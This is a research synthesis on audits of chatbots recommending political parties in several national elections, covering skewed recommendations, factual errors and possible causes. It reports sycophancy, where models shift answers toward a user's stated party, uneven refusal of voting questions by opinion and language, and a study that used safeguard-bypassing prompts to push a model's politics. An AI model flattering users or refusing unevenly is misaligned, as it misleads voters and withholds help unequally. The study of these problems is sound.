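The authority accepted that chatbots can make election information more accessible. But it called on the companies to stop people from using them for voting advice, and said that AI systems that do give it should start to meet the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk systems. Van der Burgt compared the safeguard he wanted to the way chatbots refuse to help someone build an improvised weapon. It is debatable whether voting advice deserves the same treatment, partly because refusing also blocks good advice.

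According to the authority, companies had said they were taking steps to prevent chatbots from giving voting advice, but these steps often failed. The test supports this, since the authority could collect recommendations in bulk from all four chatbots. The Euronews article includes no response from the companies. The Dutch interior ministry began talks with the large chatbot providers after the study came out.

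Researchers who commented publicly mostly supported the warning. A team at the University of Amsterdam (2025) called the results clear and said the chatbots were not ready to guide voters, but it added no new test. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Euronews that asking ChatGPT for the best party just before voting was "a hard no". Zhu was more hopeful about using AI to teach people about the political landscape, and advised them to ask about parties but not for a recommendation.

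### The second test, before the municipal elections

The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026. Local elections are harder for a chatbot because many parties exist in only one municipality and national parties do not field candidates everywhere. Local parties together win roughly a third of the vote.

In February, the authority had already told voters not to trust chatbots for local elections either. A briefing note from the interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK), *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), shows that the authority planned to present the new results to the minister on 12 March. NL Times' *voting aid* page carried a headline that day that chatbots ignored local parties.

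Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by a company that sells encrypted email and cloud storage, reports that the authority tested five chatbots, adding Anthropic's Claude to the four from October. According to the post, fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, and chatbots sometimes credited parties with policies they had never proposed, or with the opposite of what was in their programmes. The post is a second-hand account from a company with no expertise in elections, so it is weaker evidence than the authority's own description of the October test.

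If the figure is right, this omission is larger than any in the first audit. In October, the four most neglected parties made up about a quarter of the parties tested. Here, the chatbots almost entirely left out local parties, which attract about a third of voters. The comparison is fair only for requests that named a municipality, since a chatbot cannot suggest a local party without knowing where the voter lives. The 1% would also exclude replies that recommended "a local party" in general, although these might prompt a voter to look one up.

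In the October test, the chatbots put the wrong party first among parties that were all standing nationally. In a municipal election, a chatbot that misses local parties and falls back on national ones may make a different kind of error by recommending a party that is not on the voter's ballot.

Websites that use AI to generate a voting tool had similar problems in the same campaign. The ministry's note describes media reports from Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen about tools that asked voters about matters outside the council's powers and listed parties that did not exist. Most of the reports concerned a site called keus.nl. Its creator took it offline, saying it had been an interesting experiment but still had too many flaws.

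## Do chatbots favour some parties in other countries too?

Audits in Denmark, Japan, Hungary and Spain also found uneven recommendations, but different kinds of party gained in each country. Some researchers gave the chatbot a full set of opinions with a known right answer, as the Dutch authority did, while others mentioned a single concern and counted which parties the chatbot named.

### Denmark

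The closest counterpart to the Dutch test comes from CAISA, Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society. Its researchers, led by Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen, collected their data in February and March 2026, around the time of the general election. They tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They created fictitious voters from the answers real candidates had given to a voting tool run by the news site Altinget, then asked the models to recommend a party to each voter.

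Three Danish parties came up disproportionately often, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. They were the far-left Red-Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the Liberal Alliance, a low-tax party on the right. Some models never put Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats first. Obscurity can hardly explain this in Venstre's case, since it is one of the country's oldest parties and has led many governments.

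All three overlooked parties are on the right, as is the Liberal Alliance. This resembles the Dutch vacuum cleaner effect, in which chatbots recommend one party to voters who match a neighbouring party. However, the university's announcement does not report which party the models recommended for, say, a Venstre candidate. It also gives no percentages, so the size of the skew cannot be compared with the Dutch 56%.

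The right answer is also less certain than in the Dutch test, because candidates sometimes depart from their party's line. Some Venstre candidates may hold views closer to the Liberal Alliance's than to their own party's. This could explain some of the mismatches, but not why a model would never put Venstre first.

The researchers gave the models no background material, so the models relied on what they had learned in training. A chatbot that searches the web might perform differently, and perhaps better.

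### Japan

For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) ran a much larger audit in the last week before Japan's lower-house election of 8 February 2026. Each request described a man or woman in an urban or rural part of one of 11 regions. Most requests also gave the voter's left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 policies, and the rest gave no opinion. The model had to search the web and choose one of 11 parties.

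The researchers sent 36,300 such requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched the social network X. The voter's opinion affected the recommendations far more than anything else. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party 37 to 98 percentage points more often than when the voter gave no opinion. When the voter supported an amendment, recommendations of the conservative governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) rose by 50 to 68 points. The voter's gender changed the LDP's share by at most 7 points.

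A chatbot can reasonably recommend a left-wing party to someone with left-wing opinions, but the Communists held the same position on the constitution as two smaller left-wing parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats. A voting tool that scored only that issue and broke ties at random would recommend each of the three about a third of the time. The version of Grok that searched X recommended the Communists about 98% of the time.

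When the voter gave no opinion, the Communists received 0% to 7.3% of recommendations. GPT-4o Mini and the two versions of Grok named the LDP in 41% to 50% of cases, and the other two models mostly declined to answer. The models therefore had no general preference for the left.

GPT-5 Mini also declined requests with a right-leaning opinion more often (21.1%) than those with a left-leaning one (16.4%). It declined 37.9% of requests with a right-leaning opinion on foreign workers.

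In March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test with four more powerful models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found the same tendency to favour the Communists, so the problem was not limited to cheap or outdated models.

### Hungary

In a small Hungarian audit, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based group that campaigns for closer supervision of chatbots, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 23 and 24 March 2026, during the parliamentary election campaign. Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting tool, supplied the exact positions of five parties from a questionnaire it had not yet published, so the correct match for each profile was clear. Liberties submitted each profile to each chatbot ten times asking whom to vote for and ten times asking for percentage matches, which produced 200 replies.

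Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gives detailed results for two profiles, one matching the governing Fidesz and the other its main challenger, Tisza. The table shows how often each chatbot identified the matching party as the most relevant when asked for advice.

| Profile | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tisza | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

For the Tisza profile, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match in half of its replies, although polls suggested that this small party had little chance of entering parliament. In every reply, ChatGPT also discussed parties that were not standing.

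ChatGPT gave percentage matches for many parties but never for Tisza. The percentages also changed when the researchers repeated the same request. The match between the Fidesz profile and one opposition party was 25–35% in one reply and 60–70% in another.

Ten replies per profile are too few to estimate rates precisely. A chatbot that identified Tisza a quarter of the time would still miss it in all ten replies in about 6% of such tests. But the gap between the two parties is too wide to be explained by the small sample, at least for Gemini.

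Tisza, the party the chatbots overlooked, went on to win a two-thirds majority, which suggests that any effect they had was small. Simon's later summary for Liberties, *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, does not claim that the chatbots affected the result.

### Requests with less information

Many voters tell a chatbot much less than these profiles contained. Researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) and the firm Science4Insights asked chatbots 61 questions based on Spaniards' main worries in official surveys, such as which party to vote for if housing is the voter's main concern. They put each question to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and collected 1,220 replies between 9 and 11 January 2026.

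UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports that ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while the other three chatbots refused more than 90% of the time. Spain's governing Socialists (PSOE) received the most recommendations in every language and on every platform. The conservative People's Party appeared in 96.3% of replies but was recommended far less often than the PSOE. Recommendations for the far-right party Vox stayed below 6%.

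These counts show which party the chatbots tend to name, but not how often the advice was wrong. A voter worried about housing, for example, may want rent controls or fewer building regulations, and the question doesn't specify which. The chatbots also named Catalan pro-independence parties more often when the researchers asked in Catalan, which could reflect a sensible guess about where the voter lives.

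BBC Wales ran a smaller test before the Welsh parliamentary election of 7 May 2026. Its journalists posed as three fictional voters, designed with the National Centre for Social Research, and questioned six chatbots. After some follow-up prompting, every chatbot recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters. Summer reports in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* that the recommendations for the two voters with clearer political beliefs were generally similar and fitted those beliefs.

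The third, Lauren, was a lorry driver who rented a flat and worried about the cost of living and the health service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, both on the left, and Grok suggested the right-wing Reform UK. Neither reply is plainly wrong, since Lauren had expressed no view that separates these parties. When a user gives so little information, the advice may depend on which chatbot they ask.

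In Brazil, researchers have mainly tested whether chatbots name candidates at all, because the electoral court banned such recommendations in March 2026. In March, before the ban took effect, and again in May, ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) asked several chatbots whom to vote for. Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports tests by the news agency AFP in which ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still ranked candidates weeks after the ban. A ranking breaks the rule whichever candidate comes first, so a violation doesn't necessarily show a political lean.

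### Wrong facts are a separate problem

A chatbot that treats all parties equally can still make factual errors, such as giving a voter the wrong registration deadline. The largest American study before the November 2026 midterm elections mostly measured errors of this kind. The consultancy Dewey Square Group conducted it for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). The researchers took common election questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

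Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven services answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The chatbots refused, returned an error message or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

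The companies replied to the study in NPR's report, McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the connection that software developers use, so some of the public version's safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is reasonable because the public version also has its own default instructions. IFPG responded that it had compared the two versions of Claude and found similar answers.

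Anthropic added that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week of September. The figure doesn't measure how accurate the answers are, and the week fell well before most people voted. OpenAI's complaint about an unrepresentative experiment seems to concern NPR's own attempt to get chatbots to name candidates. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

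The study provides little evidence of favouritism, since a wrong deadline can harm supporters of any party. IFPG asked the chatbots about attacks on candidates, but only on Democrats, so there are no answers about Republicans to compare.

In another American study, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so an answer could fail without favouring anyone. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, seven times IFPG's 5.1%, which suggests that the two studies asked questions of different difficulty or counted errors differently.

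Scotland's results are also about accuracy. The think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI summaries, Grok and Replika on a single day before the May 2026 election, according to Local Government Lawyer. A blog post, *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation*, reports second-hand that ChatGPT was wrong 46.2% of the time and Grok about 9% in a Scottish test with 75 questions. Error rates don't measure which party a chatbot recommends. In Wales, Grok was the chatbot that recommended Reform UK to Lauren.

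### A chatbot's own answers can point the other way

Many studies described as measuring political bias give the chatbot itself a political questionnaire and compare its answers with the parties', without asking it for a voting recommendation. Its answers usually place it on the centre-left, but its advice to voters does not necessarily lean the same way.

The Danish team did both. On the questionnaire, the models came out in the centre or left of centre, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. Neither party is among the three that the models recommended too often, and one of those three, the Liberal Alliance, is well to the right.

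Results from Germany contrast more sharply, though they come from different models. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) put the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements to ChatGPT and two DeepSeek models five times each. The models agreed most with the Greens, the Left (Die Linke) and the Social Democrats, and least with the far-right AfD. When Atkinson and Saproza asked Gemini to advise German survey respondents, it recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a proximity model did and hardly ever recommended Die Linke.

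*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real motions from the Norwegian, Spanish and Dutch parliaments. In all three countries, the models' votes mostly matched those of left and centre-left parties and seldom those of the conservative right. In the Dutch audit, however, chatbots most often put the PVV first.

The two results are compatible because a model answering a questionnaire only has to choose a position, while one advising a voter has to work from that person's opinions and know which party shares them. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) found that several older models preferred left-wing candidates by default but switched to right-wing ones when the researchers gave them a right-wing slant. A preference that changes so easily may have little effect on a voter who states clear opinions, but more on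 someone like Lauren.

Even the size of the lean depends on the test. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write essays, speeches and social media posts on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. They collected 148,302 texts, scored each from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (in favour), and measured how far each model's average score was from the positions of the eight parties in parliament.

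All six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, at an average distance of about 1.5 points per issue. But Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates, and the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. Grok's texts on migration, crime and gender were clearly more conservative than the other models'.

The Swedish measure could also favour parties that gave moderate answers. The voting tools coded each party's position on an issue as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no neutral option. A model that always writes balanced text scores 0, so it comes out closest to the party that most often answered "agree" or "disagree" rather than "completely agree" or "completely disagree", whatever that party stands for. ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its closeness to a party is weak evidence that it favours that party.

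### Which parties gain

The table covers only tests that asked for a recommendation.

| Country | Parties that gained | Parties overlooked | What the chatbot received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | PVV (far right), GroenLinks-PvdA (left) | CDA, BBB, SGP, DENK | A full set of opinions |
| Denmark | Red-Green Alliance (far left), Moderates (centre), Liberal Alliance (right) | Venstre, Conservatives, Denmark Democrats | A candidate's answers |
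| Germany | AfD (far right) | Die Linke, BSW | A survey respondent's opinions and priorities |
| Hungary | Democratic Coalition (centre-left), at Tisza's expense | Tisza | A party's exact positions |
| Japan | Communists, among voters with left-leaning opinions | Reiwa, Social Democrats, Centrist Reform | One opinion |
| Spain | PSOE (centre-left) | Vox | One concern |

Neither a general bias towards the left nor a preference for large parties fits these results. A left-wing bias would match Spain, but not the AfD's gains in Germany or the PVV's in the Netherlands. The two parties that chatbots favoured in the Netherlands were large, but Hungary's most popular party nearly disappeared from their answers, and in Japan the Communists gained at the expense of a bigger centre-left party.

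Parties with distinctive positions do better under this comparison. The PVV, the AfD, the Red-Green Alliance and the Japanese Communists all have them, while the Dutch Christian Democrats and Venstre are broader parties nearer the centre. But the Danish Moderates, who campaign as centrists, and the PSOE also gained.

The vacuum cleaner effect recurs in the Netherlands, Japan and Hungary, but the kind of party that benefited varied by country.

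The sizes of these effects cannot be ranked because the studies used different methods. The Dutch and Hungarian researchers knew the right answer for each profile, the German researchers used a proximity score, and the Spanish researchers had no benchmark. The models answered from memory in the Danish research but searched the web in the Japanese research. Repeating one country's test in another with the same chatbots, profiles and scoring rule would be far more informative than another national test with its own design.

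The date of a test also matters, because companies change their products during a campaign. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search replaced its written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, partway through the group's study of American election information. A test run on one day cannot detect such changes. Miyazaki and Hall asked their questions on seven consecutive days and found that the differences between models held steady, but a week is only a small part of a campaign.

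*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen et al., 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The questions covered candidates' qualities and the likely result, among other topics, and varied in their wording and in how they described the user. Fortune (2025) reports that, during the campaign, the models came to associate Kamala Harris more with being "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Donald Trump more with being "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers could not tell what caused these shifts. Answers also changed, to varying degrees, when the user mentioned being a Democrat or Hispanic, so an audit that describes every voter in the same neutral way may miss differences that real users would encounter.

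## Why do chatbots recommend some parties and overlook others?

The researchers who ran these audits counted the chatbots' recommendations but could mostly only guess at the reasons for them. The Dutch authority does not suspect deliberate bias and blames "the way AI chatbots operate", as quoted in TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. That phrase could cover several causes, and more than one can affect the same reply.

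A hypothetical voter answers all 30 statements in a Dutch voting tool exactly as the Christian Democrats (CDA) did. GroenLinks-PvdA shares 21 of those answers and the PVV shares 18, so the tool would rank the CDA first with 100%, followed by GroenLinks-PvdA with 70% and the PVV with 60%. Based on the Dutch audit, a chatbot would probably name one of the two larger parties, GroenLinks-PvdA or the PVV, instead.

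### Prominence

Party names that often follow phrases such as "vote for" in the training text start with a higher probability, so the voter's answers have to favor another party more strongly for the chatbot to recommend it.

Suppose that, before reading any answers, a model is five times as likely to name GroenLinks-PvdA as the CDA. If the answers then favor the CDA by three to one, the model will still name GroenLinks-PvdA five times for every three times it names the CDA. But GroenLinks-PvdA disagrees with this voter on nine of the 30 statements, so a model that took every answer into account would shift the odds much further toward the CDA. Prominence can therefore keep a model from naming an exact match only if the model also uses the answers poorly.

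Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini's advice to German voters reflects how often parties appear in its training text. The far-right AfD has received a great deal of media and academic attention, while Die Linke and the BSW, a party founded by former Die Linke politicians, probably appear less often. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity also mostly left out the positions of Die Linke and the BSW when answering political questions. *AI knows who you should vote for*, from the Dutch news site IO+, likewise attributes chatbots' preference for large parties to how often people discuss those parties online, but gives no count of mentions to support this.

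A party's prominence does not fully explain how often chatbots recommend it. The clearest example is JA21, which the Dutch chatbots recommended often although it is young and gets little coverage. Venstre has been prominent in Danish politics for generations, yet some models never put it first. In Germany, many of Gemini's extra recommendations for the AfD replaced recommendations for the CDU/CSU, the country's largest party.

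JA21 might still fit a narrower version of the explanation. If much of the text about a small party concerns immigration, strict answers on immigration could lead a chatbot to name that party, even if it rarely appears elsewhere. Researchers could test this by counting how often each party appears alongside each subject.

When a chatbot searches the web, its recommendations depend on the pages it can open as well as its training text. In the Japanese results, models given left-leaning opinions recommended the Communists. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this to which sources the models could access. If that is right, a party with plenty of freely readable material could gain on better-known rivals whose coverage is behind paywalls.

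### One party for each side

The vacuum cleaner effect would arise if a model reduced a long list of answers to a short description, such as "left-wing" or "conservative", and named the party it most strongly associates with that description. Joost van der Burgt of the Dutch authority told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that AI can fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues but not all.

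For the CDA voter, such a summary would leave out the nine statements that separate her from GroenLinks-PvdA and the 12 that separate her from the PVV. The party recommended to her would then depend on which answers dominate the summary. Her views on climate might point to GroenLinks-PvdA, and her views on immigration to the PVV.

The German data support this explanation best, because Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini's choice for each person with that of a proximity model. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, while the proximity model recommended it to 19%. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the proximity model had matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the Social Democrats (SPD) to most of the people matched with Die Linke. Most errors therefore stayed on the correct side of the left-right divide, although Gemini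 recommended the CDU/CSU to a sizeable group matched with the SPD.

Gemini received each person's views on only three issues and processed 20 people at a time, which may have made parties with similar positions harder to tell apart than they would be with a 30-statement profile.

However, the best-known party on each side does not always benefit, since the AfD gained at the expense of the larger CDU/CSU. Atkinson and Saproza mention the possibility that this happened because Gemini followed a different theory of voting, the *directional* theory. Under this theory, moderate voters prefer a party that takes a strong stand on their side of an issue to one that shares their position.

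On an immigration scale from 1 to 11, with 6 as the midpoint, a voter and a moderate party might both be at 8 and a hardline party at 11. Under the proximity model, the moderate party ranks first because it is 0 points from the voter, while the hardline party is 3 points away. A directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's. Under this rule, the hardline party ranks first because it scores 2 × 5 = 10, while the moderate party scores 2 × 2 = 4.

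This would help to explain why parties with distinctive positions often gain, but not why the centrist Danish Moderates did. Parties in the Dutch case answered only agree, disagree or neutral, so the explanation would apply there only if the chatbot added its own estimate of how strongly each party held its views.

### Wrong or outdated party positions

Even a model that compares every answer will give bad advice if it has the parties' positions wrong. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately models report these positions, using 418 statements from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat for ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023. In January 2025 they asked six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, whether a named party had answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each statement. Only an exact match counted as correct, so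 random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

GPT-4o was the most accurate and Cohere's Command the least. Accuracy was especially low for the SPD and the CDU/CSU, the two big centrist parties, perhaps because their positions don't follow from a simple label. A model can predict that the AfD wants less immigration without information from its programme, but the SPD's position on shop opening hours is much less obvious. The test may also have been unfair to parties whose state branches disagree, because the question named the party and the statement but not the election.

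Mistakes about party positions can change the result for the CDA voter, but random mistakes usually do so only if the model is more accurate about some parties than others. The table uses invented accuracy rates and assumes that the parties answered only "agree" or "disagree", so every error turns an agreement into a disagreement or the reverse.

| What the model knows | CDA | GroenLinks-PvdA | PVV |
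|---|---|---|---|
| All positions correctly | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| 80% of every party's positions | 24 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| 60% of the CDA's, 80% of the others' | 18 | 18.6 | 16.8 |

*Average number of agreements with the voter, out of 30.*

With 80% accuracy, the model correctly counts 16.8 of the 21 answers that GroenLinks-PvdA shares with the voter and wrongly counts 1.8 of the nine disagreements as agreements, for a total of 18.6. If accuracy is equally low for every party, the scores move closer together but the CDA stays first. Lower accuracy for the CDA alone is enough to put GroenLinks-PvdA narrowly ahead, without any preference for its name.

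Outdated knowledge can lead a chatbot to leave a party out of its comparison. In the Hungarian test, Liberties found that Gemini gave a percentage match in every reply for Momentum, which was not standing, but in only 40% of replies for MKKP, which was on the ballot. When Liberties asked for voting advice with a profile that matched Tisza exactly, ChatGPT mentioned Tisza in two of ten replies. Gemini mentioned it in seven but identified it as the best match in only one. ChatGPT seems to have left Tisza out of consideration, while Gemini more often considered it but got the match wrong. Liberties leaves open whether a lack of information caused the skew.

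A web search can update a chatbot's knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee accurate advice. The Japanese models searched the web and still favoured the Communists over parties with the same position. Even wahl.chat, a chatbot built around party manifestos, deviated from the parties' Wahl-O-Mat positions in a quarter of cases, according to TU Dortmund University (2025).

### A political lean from training

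Models can acquire political opinions in training. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2024) moved one model's positions towards those of a right-wing group in the European Parliament by training it further on the group's speeches and using prompts that bypassed its safeguards. A model that leans towards a party might present that party's arguments more warmly, or recommend it over another that fits the voter equally well.

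However, the German and Danish results showed that recommendations often don't match the model's own political lean. Batzner and colleagues also tested the six models' own positions on the 418 statements. GPT-4o's answers agreed 75.8% with the Greens, 71.7% with Die Linke and 34.6% with the AfD, and all six models' answers agreed least with the AfD. A similar lean in Gemini would not explain why it favoured the AfD and neglected Die Linke.

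The Dutch results conflict in a similar way. When a student had ChatGPT fill in StemWijzer in 2023, its answers were closest to the Socialists (SP), DENK and D66, and furthest from JA21, BBB and the far-right FVD, according to Leiden University (2023). In the 2025 audit, chatbots hardly ever put DENK first and recommended JA21 surprisingly often, though they also neglected BBB, which fits the earlier lean. The companies had replaced their models by then, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model's political lean seems a weak explanation for its recommendations when the voter has supplied a full set of opinions.

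### Agreement with the user

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. A chatbot might therefore guess from a remark about church or an earlier conversation which party a user already likes, and recommend that party even if the user's policy views fit another one better.

Batzner and colleagues introduced the user to each model as a leading German politician, giving a name, party, gender, year of birth and education, and then asked for the model's view on political statements. When the user was introduced as a CDU/CSU politician, agreement with that party rose by over 24% for GPT-4o, over 12% for Cohere's Command R+ and a little over 2% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude's agreement rose so little partly because it often answered "neutral".

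The researchers then told the models to play the politician, using "You are" instead of "I am", and got almost the same answers. They object to the word "sycophancy" because the models seemed to adapt to whatever person the prompt described, whether or not that person was the user.

In an earlier version of the study, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) published the results for GPT-3.5 in more detail:

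| The user is a leading politician of | Agreement with that party, before and after the introduction | Party the answers then matched best |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | 61.6% → 66.3% | Greens (68.9%) |
| CDU/CSU | 54.7% → 63.4% | CDU/CSU |
| Greens | 63.5% → 73.0% | Greens |
| FDP | 53.3% → 62.0% | FDP |
| AfD | 43.3% → 54.6% | CDU/CSU and FDP (62.9% each) |
| Die Linke | 58.8% → 69.2% | Greens (69.6%, almost a tie) |

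When told which party the user belonged to, GPT-3.5 always moved its answers towards that party, but in three of the six cases they ended up closest to a neighbouring party. The information shifted the answers in the right direction more reliably than it made them match the party's programme.

These experiments measured the model's own opinions, so they don't show how far a user's identity would change a voting recommendation. In Japan, the voter's gender mattered far less than a single policy opinion. Agreement with the user also cannot explain most of the skew in the audits. Atkinson and Saproza withheld personal details from Gemini, and Liberties started each Hungarian test in a clean session, so the chatbots had little information about the user except policy views. With real users, the effect could add to the other causes, because many will ask for advice in an account that already holds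 months of conversations.

### The same voter, asked differently

A chatbot's recommendation can also depend on how a voter presents their opinions. When Democracy Reporting International asked which party suited someone concerned about climate change, two versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity strongly favored the Greens and the SPD. Voters with the same concerns may therefore get different shortlists depending on which one they mention first.

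In Hungary, the form of the request mattered too. ChatGPT occasionally mentioned Tisza when Liberties asked for advice, but never when it asked for percentage matches. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe put the 38 statements from the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat to ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. According to a summary by the research institute DIW Berlin, the wording of the prompt can affect the models' answers.

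The order of the answers could matter in the same way. A model processes them in sequence, and if it summarizes the CDA voter from the first few, starting with immigration could produce different advice from starting with climate.

Language may affect a chatbot's recommendations through both its training data and the cues a user's language gives about the user. The University of Copenhagen points out that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language sources, typically American ones, so it is unclear how much information they have about Danish politics. In the Spanish audit, however, the same party led in all four languages.

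Studies seem to disagree about how much chatbots' answers vary between runs. In Hungary, one party's match with the same profile varied by tens of percentage points. Batzner and colleagues asked every question ten times and found that a model's overall agreement with a party typically varied by less than 2 percentage points. They took this as a sign of consistent answers, but averaging over 418 statements hides a lot of variation that can affect the answer a voter gets from asking once. If a model chose between "agree" and "neutral" by coin toss for every statement, its overall score would vary by only about 1.2 points from run to run (0.25 divided by the square root of 418).

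### Tests that would separate the causes

Researchers could give a chatbot the CDA voter's profile again and change one thing at a time, repeating each version many times.

| Change | What it would mean if the skew disappeared |
|---|---|
| Give the chatbot every party's correct positions, with the party names | The chatbot had the positions wrong or out of date |
| Give it the positions but call the parties "Party A", "Party B" and so on | If correct positions alone had not helped, the names caused the skew, through prominence or a political lean |
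| Use only statements on which neighbouring parties disagree | The chatbot had been sorting voters by side |
| Remove personal details and earlier chats | The chatbot had been guessing the user's party |

A model may recognise a party from its positions even under a neutral label. Researchers could therefore also swap two parties' names, so that the CDA's answers appear under the PVV's name and the PVV's answers under the CDA's. A chatbot that followed the names would still recommend "CDA" to the CDA voter, while one that followed the answers would recommend "PVV".

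Researchers could also ask the chatbot for each party's position on all 30 statements and then calculate the ranking themselves from its answers. If GroenLinks-PvdA came first, errors about the parties' positions would be enough to explain the bad advice. If the CDA came first and the chatbot still recommended GroenLinks-PvdA, the fault would lie in how it compared the parties or in a bias toward familiar party names.

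The effects of prominence and political lean are harder to separate, since either could lead a chatbot to favor a party's name. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on texts that argue for a party's positions without naming it, and another on neutral texts that name the party often. If only the second copy then recommended the party to the same voters more often than before, that would suggest prominence was the cause.

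## Can a chatbot help voters choose a party that fits their views?

The audits compared chatbots' advice with a correct answer, and the advice was often wrong. But voters also choose parties that don't fit their views when they decide on their own. A chatbot that picks the wrong party a third of the time could still help someone who would otherwise have chosen worse.

Atkinson and Saproza argue for chatbot advice on the grounds that most people have little reason to research the parties themselves. Finding out where every party stands takes hours, and a single vote almost never decides an election. Political scientists call staying uninformed for this reason *rational ignorance*. Ties to a class, a church or a party once gave many voters a shortcut, but those ties have weakened. Earlier research found that poorly informed voters tend to support parties that match their views less well.

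A chatbot could tell voters what each party stands for, so they would only have to know what they themselves want. If the advice were good, the people who know least about politics would gain most from it, and parliament would reflect voters' wishes more closely.

### Advice for 6,022 German voters

To test this, Atkinson and Saproza used a survey conducted after Germany's February 2025 federal election. They selected the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted. Each had answered questions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, using the scales from the first section's example. They gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers and asked which party each person should vote for.

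They then scored the advice with the proximity formula described earlier, taking the positions of seven parties from a survey of political scientists. They used two measures:

**Congruence gained = match with the recommended party − match with the party the person voted for**

**Congruence missed = match with the closest party − match with the recommended party**

The first measure shows whether the advice beats the voter's own choice, and the second how far it falls short of the best available choice. In the invented example from the first section, the voter's scores were −20 for Party A, −23 for Party B and −57 for Party C. If that person had voted for Party B, the possible results would be:

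| Chatbot recommends | Congruence gained | Congruence missed |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 3 | 0 |
| Party B | 0 | 3 |
| Party C | −34 | 37 |

Gemini's advice would have matched just over 50% of the German voters with a party closer to their views than the one they voted for. It recommended the party they had voted for to just over a third, and would have given just over 12% a worse match. The average gain was a modest 7.84 points on a scale where the largest possible distance between a voter and a party is 150. This is like moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on a single issue of the highest importance.

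Gemini chose the same party as the proximity model for about 68% of voters. Random picks among seven parties would match the model's choice about 14% of the time. The other 32% of voters received imperfect advice, but only the 12% mentioned above would have got a worse match by following it than from their own vote. The remaining 20% would have done at least as well.

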